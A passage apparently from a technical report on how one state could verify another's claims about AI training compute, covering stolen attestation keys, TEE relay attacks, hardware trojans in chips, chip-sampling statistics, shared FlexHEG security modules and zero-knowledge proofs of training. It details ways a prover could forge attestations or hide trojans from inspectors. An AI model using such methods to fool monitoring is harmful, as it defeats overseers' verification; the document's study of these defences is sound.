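where H is the number of operations P wants to hide, r is the speed of one accelerator in operations per second, and T is the time available in seconds. With H = 10²⁴, r = 10¹⁵ and T = 10⁷ (about 116 days), k is 12.5, so P needs 13 keys. To hide 10²⁶ operations in the same time, it would need all 1,250. Recording identities therefore makes a large fraud much more laborious, but it does little against a hidden run just over a low threshold.

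### Revocation and surprise checks

Once V knows that P has stolen a key, V can stop accepting that key. Sakurai points out that whoever keeps the list of approved machines can remove one faster than the chip's vendor can process a revocation. But V can't detect the theft by checking signatures, because the forged reports carry valid ones. It might learn of the theft from a defector, from an inspector who finds an extra device in a server, or from two contradictory reports under one identity.

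Revoking one key removes one server from the list. After finding one stolen key, V would have good reason to suspect the other 1,249 servers, but if it revoked all their keys, P would lose its evidence for any honest work done on them too. P would also want rules about who may revoke keys. If V were the United States, the vendor would be subject to V's laws, and P might fear losing its evidence during an unrelated dispute.

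V could also demand fresh attestations at random times. A server whose key P has stolen would pass every time, but any other server would have to be running the approved program when V asks, unless P has found another way to make it sign a false measurement, as with DDRop. If an unattacked server spends a tenth of its time on secret work and can't switch back before the answer is due, 30 random checks have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching it at least once. Random checks thus confine P's cheating to the servers it has attacked, but P can choose how many servers to attack.

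V also has to make sure that the right machine answered. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for one server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this relay. Sakurai proposes comparing the chip identity in each report with a list of machines in trusted hands. This exposes a relay through an unlisted machine, but it doesn't help if P has attacked a machine on the list.

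### What guards would change

Chip vendors and researchers now want to show customers who looks after a machine. A July 2026 draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describes signed statements that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. AMD can give a registered cloud company its own signing key. Sakurai's system lets any organisation certify the identities of its own machines on any supported chip, and adds only about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel machines.

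None of this helps V if P is the named owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the listed machines, and makes each organisation responsible for its own guards. Between rival states, V's inspectors would have to help guard the machines and sign the list themselves.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, comes closer to what V needs. Its members keep a joint register of where each chip is. A majority must approve each new machine, and members may also require witnesses on site or tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai counts these steps as a drawback because they are expensive for ordinary companies, but two states that distrust each other would probably want most of them.

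Guarding the servers does not help if someone has already extracted their keys. In the Intel support forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod raises the case of a second-hand processor whose key someone extracted months or years before installation. China has bought millions of Nvidia accelerators, and V has no record of who has handled the servers around them. V could ask P to fit new processors straight from the maker while inspectors watch. This would replace the parts that hold the 1,250 keys, and should cost far less than 10,000 new accelerators. Sakurai also mentions a factory reset for SGX machines, which clears platform information that someone could later use to forge reports.

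The same attacks can expose secrets inside a protected virtual machine, so an inspector guarding a server alone might steal the model P is trying to keep secret. Since neither side could safely leave the other unsupervised near the machines, they would need joint patrols, or locks that open only when both are present.

### Where attestation still helps

Attestation makes a false training record harder to support, because P has to attack servers physically or find a new software flaw instead of just editing a log file. More people also have to know about the deception. These obstacles matter most for parties weaker than a state. For example, a company that rents servers in someone else's data centre can't open them, so it can't use TEE.fail or DDRop without the host's help.

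Attestation is also more useful at a small site that both states guard. P might let V choose segments of the training run and repeat them there, and both sides could use attestation to check which program is running. Guarding a few dozen servers around the clock is much easier than guarding 1,250, but P's other machines would still be unguarded.

Gloria Z argues that commercial demand will improve TEEs, whose security problems she considers numerous but fixable. Companies including Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run private AI services in TEEs, so they have a financial reason to repair the flaws. She concedes that a company gains little by protecting these services against extreme adversaries. Intel and AMD have treated physical attacks by the host as out of scope for years and sold the products anyway, so governments that want protection against such attacks will probably have to pay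 for it themselves.

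## Inspecting silicon and building security hardware that both states could accept

Guards can keep P's technicians away from a server, but they can't detect tampering that happened before the chips arrived. If P's own foundry made the chips, V must either examine the silicon or persuade P to use security hardware that both states helped make.

Engineers describe what a chip should do in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software turns this description into a list of *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. It then produces a *layout*, a drawing that fixes the position of every cell and wire. The foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to manufacture the chip.

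V must therefore check both that the silicon matches P's declared layout and that the declared design has no backdoors. At level 2, V can get the layout from a designer outside P's control. At level 3, P's engineers could have written a backdoor into the original description, and the chip would still match its layout.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

To make the comparison, a laboratory removes the chip from its package, grinds and etches it down to the layer it wants, and photographs that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then aligns the photographs with the layout and looks for differences. This process destroys the chip. Some methods leave it intact, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that they either need a particle accelerator as an X-ray source or produce images with limited resolution.

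A German-led team under Endres Puschner published a test of the microscope method in 2023. They had four chips, one each from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations (smaller numbers mean finer, newer processes), and the design files for each. They couldn't build a trojan into a finished chip, so the chips' designer altered the design files, and the rest of the team searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough to check by hand.

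The misses on the newest chip could have had two causes. The pictures were worse, since at 28 nanometres a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Or the cells might look more alike. A better microscope would help with dust but not with cells that look identical.

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to separate the two explanations. They located the *vias*, tiny vertical connectors that show up as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to filter out noise. Then they compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90 and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none, though some pairs came close. Sharper images of the same kind would not separate these look-alikes, most of which are logical opposites, such as an inverter, which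 turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged.

The new method also did better on the original test. Of Puschner's 40 changes, 24 replaced one standard cell with another, and Dorschel and colleagues compared the results for those:

| Chip generation | Cells replaced | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
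| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright blemishes that the software misclassified as vias. The older method worked well on those images, so a laboratory could run both methods.

The clean record in 2026 is less reassuring than it looks because Puschner's team chose the replacements at random, while an attacker would choose replacements that look like the original cells. Dorschel and colleagues tried this in layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor core. Replacing three cells at 65 nanometres, or two at 28, made the processor give every program full control of the machine. They did not manufacture the altered chips, and a change this crude would become obvious as soon as a program did something it shouldn't be allowed to. A version activated only by a secret trigger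 would need many more replacements.

An honest designer can avoid the problem by not using the look-alike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre Ibex design increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. The foundry could still slip in an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs there.

These four chips are old and have only about 1.5 million cells in total, whereas a modern AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and is made with a much finer process. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as processes shrink. That seems plausible, although they had only one 28-nanometre library as evidence.

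### Trojans that don't replace a cell

Dorschel and colleagues considered only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. They say no practical defence exists against a foundry that can do anything it likes. Two older experiments illustrate what else a foundry could do.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes trojans that add no wires or transistors. A foundry adds impurities called dopants to small regions of silicon to control how each region conducts. Changing the dopant in part of a cell can fix its output at a constant value without changing the visible wiring.

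They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, so an outsider would normally need up to 2¹²⁸ guesses to find one. The trojan holds most of the generator's internal state constant, so that only a few bits remain unpredictable, and the attacker decides how many. With 32 unpredictable bits there are about 4 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can work through quickly. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and the standard American test suite for random numbers. A trojan here would be particularly bad for V, because P could work out any new key the chip generated during re-keying.

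Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can distinguish a chip's dopants if the laboratory strips the chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the silicon. They tested this on a chip that used altered dopants to prevent copying. Becker and colleagues had used the same technique for their trojan a year earlier, and thought it would be practically invisible to optical inspection. Distinguishing the dopants can require up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer does, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip would be expensive and hard to get.

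In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) took nearly the opposite approach, adding a circuit as small as a single cell to an empty part of an existing layout. The circuit stores a little electric charge whenever a certain wire switches, and in normal use the charge leaks away. A program designed to switch the wire fast enough can make the charge build up, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor. The researchers had the chip manufactured, and the attack worked. A varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger it.

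Yang and colleagues point out a trade-off between the two kinds of trojan. A dopant change leaves very little to see, but it is hard to combine with an elaborate trigger, so ordinary testing is more likely to reveal it. An added circuit with an unlikely trigger can escape testing, but a microscope can detect the extra circuitry. V would therefore want to both test the chips and image them. Testing is the weaker method here because V can find the trigger only by luck, while P knows it, operates the machines, and can use it after the inspectors have left.

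Researchers built all of these trojans. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported one in practice, so the experiments show what a foundry could do but not how often foundries do it.

### How many chips to open

Since inspection destroys the chip, V can only examine a sample. If a fraction f of the chips is altered and V picks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is

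1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1 percent, V needs 299 chips to reach 95 percent. That is about 3 percent of a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, or $9 million worth if each costs $30,000. One percent is a realistic figure for the cheating, because in the earlier example P needed about 13 servers of eight accelerators, or 104 accelerators out of 10,000, to hide 10²⁴ operations.

Such an inspection requires little computing. Dorschel and colleagues needed about 23 hours on a laptop for the 28-nanometre chip, though analysing an accelerator would take far longer. Preparing and photographing 300 large chips would probably be the main burden.

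V has to choose the chips itself, preferably from the machines P is about to use, because P would supply good ones if it chose the sample. P could also alter other chips after the inspection, so V would still need the guards and seals that protect against tampering at level 1.

V must destroy far more chips if P alters only a few. With f at 0.1 percent, the formula gives nearly 3,000, though the true figure for a cluster of 10,000 is about 2,600 because V never picks the same chip twice. If P has altered a single chip, V would have to destroy 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

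Training a large model takes many chips, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that extracting a powerful model from a system of protected chips may require compromising only one. They suggest testing perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones is 63 percent. (Their footnote mistakenly gives this as the chance that none is sampled.) For a batch of 100, the chance is only about 10 percent, which would deter a prover only if it stood to lose more than ten times as much from exposure as it could gain from cheating.

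A flaw in every chip defeats the sum in a different way. V is certain to pick a flawed chip, since they all are, but it also has to recognise the flaw. Let d be the probability that the laboratory recognises an altered chip when it has one on the table. The chance of finding P out is then

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ.

If f is 1 percent and d is one half, V needs about 600 chips instead of 300. If d is zero, the chance of detection is zero however many chips V samples. When V compares chips with the layout, d is zero if P put the backdoor in the layout itself, because every chip would match. V would then learn no more from 300 chips than from one. Sampling more chips helps V find a few altered ones, but V needs a better analysis of the design to find a flaw they all share.

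### When P also designed the chip

V would need P's original description of the accelerator to analyse the design. P has good reason to refuse, because the description is among its chip industry's most valuable secrets and V's companies compete with that industry.

Even if P agreed, V would have to determine whether a scan of the chip's layout matches the description in code, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. The software that translates the code into a layout makes a huge number of choices, and at level 3 P may also have supplied the library of cells. V could ask for the same software and settings and repeat the translation itself, but it would then have to trust the software.

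Then V would have to read the description and find any backdoor in it. A careful engineer can make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake or an odd but harmless choice. Aarne and Petrie give two examples from cryptography, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both far simpler than an accelerator. Anyone could read these American standards, yet people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening them on purpose.

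Even if V managed all this and was sure that every accelerator's silicon was clean, P's chip company would still control three things that can't be seen under a microscope. It may have kept copies of the device keys, it can sign new firmware, and it publishes the reference hashes.

Inspectors could verify the hashes by compiling the source code, and re-keying the chips, if they allow it, would make copied keys useless. The authority to sign firmware is a harder problem. The Nvidia and Huawei designs accept the vendor's signature alone, so P could sign an altered version after the inspectors left. To prevent this, P's company would have to build the chip from the start to require V's signature too.

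### A security module from both states

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes security hardware called FlexHEG. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a separate security processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the security processor, which could read, encrypt or block it, or sign a statement about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a tamper sensor would trigger a circuit that erases the secrets on both chips and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

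To support P's claim about a training run, the security processor could hash the incoming data and outgoing weights, count the operations the accelerator was instructed to perform, and sign a record of the hashes and the count. V would receive the signed record but not the model.

Building this jointly would take away most of what P controls at level 3. The security processor's design would be open, so V's engineers could read all of it. Its firmware would be open source, so V could compile the code and compute the reference hash. The processor would accept new firmware only with signatures from an agreed number of parties, which could mean both states. If the processor also generated its key with both sides present, P's chip company would have no master list of keys to copy. P could keep the accelerator's design secret, because V would rely on the module next to it.

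The module is also much easier to inspect than an accelerator. It could be a small chip, and the two states could have it made on an older process, where microscope inspection works better. They could leave out the look-alike cells and lose almost nothing, and they could let each other's engineers attack the layout before production. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a similar contest, in which four teams with 23 chip designers in total tried to secure layouts while three experts worked against them. However, a chip made on an older process is slower, and the module has to encrypt everything an accelerator exchanges with its neighbours. Even the older Ascend 910A has links that carry 60 gigabytes per second.

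Aarne and Petrie discuss three ways to design the module. The two states could adopt an existing open-source design, such as OpenTitan (which uses the Ibex core) or Caliptra. This would be quick, but a suspicious state might worry that the design already had a subtle weakness before it got involved. They could instead design a module together from scratch and make each other justify every choice, which makes a hidden weakness harder to introduce. Or each state could build its own version.

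In this last arrangement, the enclosure would contain two security processors with the same specification, one from each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. V could then rely on its own processor's signature without trusting P's. P would have some protection against V using its processor to spy, since that processor could only send out what P's had also produced. Aarne and Petrie leave the technical details open, and some are difficult. For example, two honest processors would generate different random numbers, so an exact comparison of outputs can't cover the steps that use randomness. The second processor would also raise the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase from about 5 percent of the accelerator's price to 10 percent would be bearable.

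Aarne and Petrie worry more about the enclosure than the processor. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit follows its specification, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure is tamper-proof. V's own processor would be in P's building, where P's technicians could try to extract its key, as researchers did with Intel's processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each side supplying one. They also suggest letting each side build the enclosures for the other side's accelerators, which would give V a strong reason to make P's enclosures hard to break.

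The factory would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, production machines that make only the approved design, and independent tests of every security processor. They also want to assign finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody can arrange to receive a doctored batch. Random assignment works less well against a state than against a company, because if P and V each took half of the output, P would still receive about half of the devices it had doctored.

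### The doubts about shared hardware

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of FlexHEG would work but uncertain how secure it could be. Their prototype used off-the-shelf parts, was meant to cost less than $5,000 including the accelerator, and was not designed to meet all of their security requirements.

P might also object to what the module can do. In the original proposal, the security processor could require a firmware update every three months or so and block the accelerator if none arrived. If updates need signatures from both states, V could switch off P's accelerators by refusing to sign. China complained in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 might allow "remote shutdown", so it would be unlikely to welcome a module designed to allow it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that every chip could always return to a permanently approved basic version of the firmware, whose only rule might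 be a limit on cluster size. To verify a training claim, the states could also remove the blocking function and have the module only report. P would have less to fear from that version, and V would still get evidence of a violation but couldn't use the module to stop it.

Rival states have already tried to share trusted electronics in nuclear arms control, and the results are not encouraging. To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, an inspector would want to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a sealed instrument that takes the full measurement and displays only a green or red light. The host fears that the instrument will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green.

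The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began to develop one together in 2007. No treaty has used one to confirm that a warhead is real. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia let inspectors use radiation detectors, but for the simpler job of confirming that an object was not nuclear. Researchers at Princeton later built a prototype information barrier around a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. They chose such an old chip partly because its designers could hardly have planned a backdoor to undermine warhead inspections half a century later.

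Politics explains part of this record, since states that don't agree to count warheads have no use for an instrument that identifies them. But the instruments were much simpler than a FlexHEG module. A chip from the 1970s is fast enough for a radiation detector, which can take several minutes to switch on a light, but not for a security processor that has to keep up with an AI accelerator.

The hardware may also come too late for an agreement on AI. Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years. The two states would then have to review the design, set up supervised production and fit the modules to enough accelerators to matter. A reasonable guess for the whole process is six to ten years. Baker and colleagues consider monitoring devices that could be fitted to existing machines, which would at least avoid replacing the accelerators.

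Supporters can reply that the two states only have to agree on a small module, not develop or inspect a whole new accelerator. They could take much of the module from existing open designs, and each side's chip companies could keep developing accelerators. This answers much of the objection about time. It also makes the sampling cheaper, because V would destroy 300 small security processors instead of 300 accelerators.

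But the module can only report what passes through it. P's accelerator, which sits in the same enclosure, could contain a trojan that does more work than its instructions call for. For that hidden work to be useful, P would have to disguise the data it needs and the results it sends out as part of the declared run. This is much harder than forging a signature, though nobody has shown it is impossible. P's foundry could also make accelerators without the module, and inspecting the declared accelerators would not reveal the others.

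## Why a cryptographic proof does not depend on the machine that made it

A verifier can sometimes check the result of a computation without inspecting the machine that did it, or even knowing what kind of machine it was. The simplest example is a check on matrix multiplication. Proofs of training rely on the same idea, because most of the arithmetic in training a model is matrix multiplication.

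### Checking a matrix product

Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). P claims that their product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). All arithmetic is modulo 97, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97.

V could multiply A and B itself. Instead it waits until P has sent C and then picks two random numbers from 0 to 96, say r = (10, 20). It multiplies r by B and the result by A, and separately multiplies r by C:

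Br = (73, 36)

A(Br) = (48, 72)

Cr = (48, 72)

The last two lines match, so V accepts. If P had changed the last entry of C from 50 to 51, Cr would have been (48, 92), and V would have rejected it. The second number would have been off by 20, V's second random number, so the false matrix would have passed only if V had drawn a 0 there, which has a probability of 1/97.

P can't improve these odds by changing other entries or more of them. Let E be the difference between P's matrix C and the true product. C passes only if Er is zero. If C is wrong, at least one row of E has an entry that isn't zero. Whatever V draws for the other positions in r, only one of the 97 possible numbers at that entry's position makes the row's product with r zero. So any wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/97. If V repeats the check five times with fresh numbers, the probability falls to at most one in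 8.6 billion. V could also use a larger prime, such as 2⁶¹ − 1, so that a single check misses an error at most about once in 2.3 billion billion tries.

*Lecture 3*, a set of slides from a Georgetown University course, calls this check Freivalds' protocol and notes that it is much faster than the fastest known ways of multiplying the matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes 300 million multiplications, while the ordinary method takes a trillion.

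The 1/97 comes from V's random choice of r, so it is the same whether C comes from an honest accelerator, one with a hardware trojan or a person working by hand. P gains an advantage only if it can predict r before sending C.

### What soundness guarantees

The general form of this guarantee is soundness. For every false statement, and for every efficient prover P*,

Pr(V accepts) ≤ ε

where the probability is over V's own random choices. "Efficient" means that P* finishes in a feasible amount of time. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, state the property in this form for proofs about language models. Their prover may ignore the protocol and do whatever it likes to get a false statement accepted.

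P* stands for any method of producing the messages that V receives. One such method is to run honest software on accelerators with a backdoor. Another is to have ten thousand engineers design a chip solely to deceive V. The guarantee covers all of these methods, so it holds even if the accelerator is rigged.

An attestation, by contrast, is only as trustworthy as the chip that produced it, which P may have compromised at the factory. The soundness of a proof depends instead on V's random numbers being unpredictable, V's checking program being correct, and P being unable to break the cryptography.

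By Bayes' rule, an attestation that P can forge does not change V's odds that the claim is true. But if a true claim always passes and a false one passes with probability at most ε, an accepted proof multiplies those odds by at least 1/ε. Even the toy check multiplies them by 97.

### Matrices that V never sees

V can't use Freivalds' protocol directly on P's training run because V would need the matrices, which contain P's secret weights and data. With the *sumcheck protocol*, P can keep the matrices and answer a few questions about them instead.

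P first turns each matrix into a polynomial. If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, the polynomial for A is

a(x, z) = 1 + 2x + z

which gives the entry in row x and column z. For example, a(1, 0) = 3. In the same way, b(z, y) = 5 + 2z + y gives the entries of B, and c(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy gives those of C. The polynomials also have values at points that don't correspond to any entry, such as a(10, 30) = 51. A larger matrix needs more variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers.

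The rule for multiplying matrices then becomes

c(x, y) = a(x, 0) × b(0, y) + a(x, 1) × b(1, y)

If C is correct, this equation holds for all x and y, not just for 0 and 1. V can therefore test it at a random point. Suppose P has committed to all three matrices.

1. V picks x = 10 and y = 20 at random, and P reveals that c(10, 20) = 52. P now has to show that a(10, z) × b(z, 20), added up over z = 0 and z = 1, comes to 52.
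2. P sends this product as a polynomial in z, g(z) = 40 + 67z + 2z². V checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 12 = 52.
3. V picks z = 30 at random and calculates g(30) = 67. P reveals a(10, 30) = 51 and b(30, 20) = 85. Their product is 67 modulo 97, so V accepts.

If P had committed to the false C with 51 in the corner, c(10, 20) would be 58. The true g adds up to 52, so P would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so V would catch the lie at least 95 times in 97 by checking at a random z. P could also escape earlier if x or y happened to be 0, because the false c and the true c agree there. That adds about 2 percent, so P's total chance of escape is at most 4/97.

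Katz's lecture slides, *ZK Proofs*, describe the protocol for any polynomial with n variables, where P claims to know the polynomial's sum over all 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones. In each round, P sends a polynomial in one of the variables, and V checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim. V then sets that variable to a random number, which produces a new claim with one fewer variable. After n rounds, V needs only the value of the original polynomial at one random point.

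For matrices with 2ᵇ rows and columns, b rounds are enough, and the error is at most

ε = 2b/|F| + 2b/|F| = 4b/|F|

where |F| is the prime. The first term is the chance that the false c and the true one agree at V's random point. It comes from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which *Lecture 3* also covers: two different polynomials of total degree d agree at a random point with a probability of at most d/|F|. Here d is 2b. The second term allows for P getting lucky in one of the b rounds, each of which uses a polynomial of degree 2.

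With b = 14, each matrix has 16,384 rows and 268 million entries. P can describe each round's polynomial with three numbers, so V receives 42 numbers over the sumcheck's 14 rounds. If the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance that V accepts a false product is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### Holding P to one set of matrices

V still has to know that 51 is the value of a(10, 30). If P could choose the number after seeing V's question, it could make any claim pass V's check. An ordinary hash would fix the matrix in advance, but V would need to see the whole matrix to check the value against the hash.

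A *polynomial commitment* avoids this. P publishes a short value that fixes the polynomial a before V picks any random numbers. Later, P can *open* the commitment at one point by sending the polynomial's value there and a proof that the committed polynomial has that value.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, build on a method called a Pedersen commitment. To commit to the numbers s₀, s₁ and so on, P computes

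com = h^ρ × g₀^s₀ × g₁^s₁ × …

Here h and the g's are public elements of a suitable mathematical group, and ρ is a random number that hides the contents. If P could open one commitment to two different sets of numbers, it could solve the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. In the version Sun and colleagues use, the commitment's size grows with the square root of the number of entries.

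Soundness has to specify an *efficient* prover because the commitments only hold against an opponent that can't break the cryptography. Sumcheck by itself works even against one with unlimited computing power. The commitments' limitation matters for one kind of machine, a large enough quantum computer, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem. A state that secretly had one could cheat in this scheme. V could reduce that risk by requiring commitments built from hash functions, which have no known weakness of this kind.

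### Building a proof of training

Sun and colleagues describe a setting in which the prover might be an AI company and the verifier a government agency. The two agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of training steps, the method of updating the weights and the learning rates. P and V would also have to agree on these beforehand.

P starts by publishing commitments to its dataset and its initial weights. The agreed procedure must also specify the order of the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampler whose choice of examples for each step is part of what P proves. P could use a random seed to pick the examples and prove that each batch came from the right positions in the committed dataset. The paper contains unrelated passages about Wi-Fi sensing, so its performance figures need caution, but the sampler design makes sense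 on its own.

The protocol must also restrict how P chooses the initial weights. If P could choose them freely, it could secretly train a model, commit to the result as its "initial" weights and then prove one small, harmless training step. V can prevent this by requiring P to generate the initial weights from a public random seed.

The next task is to write each training step as equations. For a simple layer with input X and weights W, the forward pass calculates the layer's output H:

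Z = XW

H = ReLU(Z)

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The backward pass then works out how the model's error would change if each number changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradients, written G:

G_Z = G_H ⊙ S

G_W = Xᵀ G_Z

G_X = G_Z Wᵀ

S contains a 1 wherever Z is positive and a 0 elsewhere, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The layer after this one supplies G_H, and G_X goes back to the layer before it. Finally, the update moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, with η as the learning rate:

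W_new = W − ηG_W

Three of these equations are matrix products, which P can prove with sumcheck. Additions and entry-by-entry products are also easy to express as polynomials. ReLU is harder because it depends on whether a number is positive, and a comparison is neither a sum nor a product.

Sun and colleagues solve this by having P commit to two extra values for each entry of Z, its absolute value M and its sign S. Two equations then link them to the input and output of ReLU:

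Z = M × (2S − 1)

H = M × S

If Z is 5, an honest P uses M = 5 and S = 1, so H is 5. But P could still cheat if it only had to satisfy these equations. Modulo 97, −5 is the same as 92, so P could use M = 92 and S = 0. The first equation would hold, but H would be 0 instead of 5. P therefore also has to prove that S is 0 or 1 and that M is in the range for positive numbers.

V can check these two equations and the one for G_Z together. It picks a random number r, multiplies the second equation by r and the third by r², and adds all three. If any of the three is false for some entry, at most two values of r can make the sum true for that entry.

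A language model also uses exponentials and square roots. Liang and colleagues handle these with public lookup tables, and P proves that each input-output pair appears in the table.

Rounding needs the same care. Accelerators normally train with floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. The proof systems work with whole numbers and represent fractions by scaling them up. If P trained its model in the usual way and then proved a whole-number version of the run, that version would produce slightly different weights, and their hash wouldn't match the one P had published. So P has to train the model in arithmetic that the proof can reproduce exactly.

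### Linking the steps

A proof of a training run must show that each step is correct and that it starts where the previous one stopped. Without the second requirement, P could present correct steps from a thousand unrelated runs as one run.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) links the training steps by having P commit to the new weights after every step and attach a proof that all the steps so far were correct. The proof for step 2 starts from the commitment that ended step 1, and shows both that P carried out step 2 correctly and that the proof for step 1 passes V's check. Each later proof covers the one before it in the same way, a technique called *recursion*, so V only needs to check the last proof.

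For an image classifier with 10 million weights, the final proof is 1.63 megabytes and V can check it in 130 milliseconds. Neither figure depends on the number of training steps or the size of the dataset. P needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step.

Sun and colleagues take another approach. Since P has to commit to the tables of numbers between layers anyway, it can stack the tables from many layers and steps and prove all the multiplications together, in any order. The shared tables still link the calculations, because each calculation's output table must be the next one's input.

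The chance of error grows with the length of the run. Suppose a run has a million steps, each with a million matrix products the size of the earlier example. If V adds up the error bounds, the chance that a lie goes undetected is up to one in 40,000 with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. That is too high for a treaty, but a prime of about 2²⁵⁵ easily lowers it to around 10⁻⁶³.

V checks the result by running a program on its own machine. The program takes the agreed procedure, the proof, and the commitments to the dataset, initial weights and final weights, and either accepts or rejects. P must also show that the commitment to the final weights matches the hash it published, unless the two states use the commitment itself as the model's fingerprint.

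Liang and colleagues' paper has "proof of training" in its title, but its method proves only how well a committed language model scores on texts that the verifier picks after the commitment. It leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates because proving them would take too much computation for large models. V could use it to confirm what P's model can do, but not how P trained it.

### What V is entitled to believe

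Suppose P publishes its commitments, proves the whole run, and V's program accepts. V may then believe the following:

*P knows a dataset and initial weights that match its commitments, and the agreed procedure, applied to them, produces exactly the published model.*

V could be wrong if P passed the check by chance (probability at most ε), if P broke the cryptography, or if V's own program or random numbers were faulty.

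The proof must show that P *knows* a dataset that matches the hash and leads to the published model. Proving only that such a dataset *exists* would mean little, because a hash is much shorter than a dataset. A huge number of possible datasets therefore share the same hash, and P might have no idea which of them leads to the model. Cryptographers therefore use a stronger form of soundness, called *knowledge soundness*, which requires that anyone who could study and rerun a successful prover could, in principle, extract a suitable dataset from it.

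This covers the first two parts of P's claim, that the model is the published one and that it results from the stated procedure on the committed data. The third part, about the limit on computing, then follows by arithmetic.

V doesn't learn when or where P did the computing, or on what chips. P could have used Nvidia accelerators, Huawei accelerators or a mixture, and the proof would be equally valid. V also doesn't learn what P did with its other machines, and it knows the dataset only by its commitment. If the agreement banned certain kinds of data, P would have to prove separately that the dataset contained none.

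Soundness also changes the deterrence calculation. For a false statement of this kind, the probability p that V catches P is at least 1 − ε, which is practically 1. V also rejects the claim immediately, so P gains nothing from having it accepted.

Even an honest P could produce a proof that V would reject if one of P's accelerators made an undetected error. But P can run V's checking program itself before sending the proof, so it has little excuse for sending one that fails.

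### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Researchers first applied this idea to untrustworthy chips about a decade ago. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald et al., 2016) considers a government or company that needs a fast ASIC, a chip built for one application, but can't get one from a foundry it trusts. By the paper's count, only five countries had top-end foundries. India's technology was 25 years behind and about 100 million times worse, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

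The Zebra system pairs two chips. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the fast one, which does the computation and proves each result. A trusted foundry makes the slow one, which checks the proofs. The fast chip's designer may have been malicious (roughly level 3), the foundry may have altered the design (roughly level 2), or someone may have swapped the chip for a counterfeit in transit (roughly level 1).

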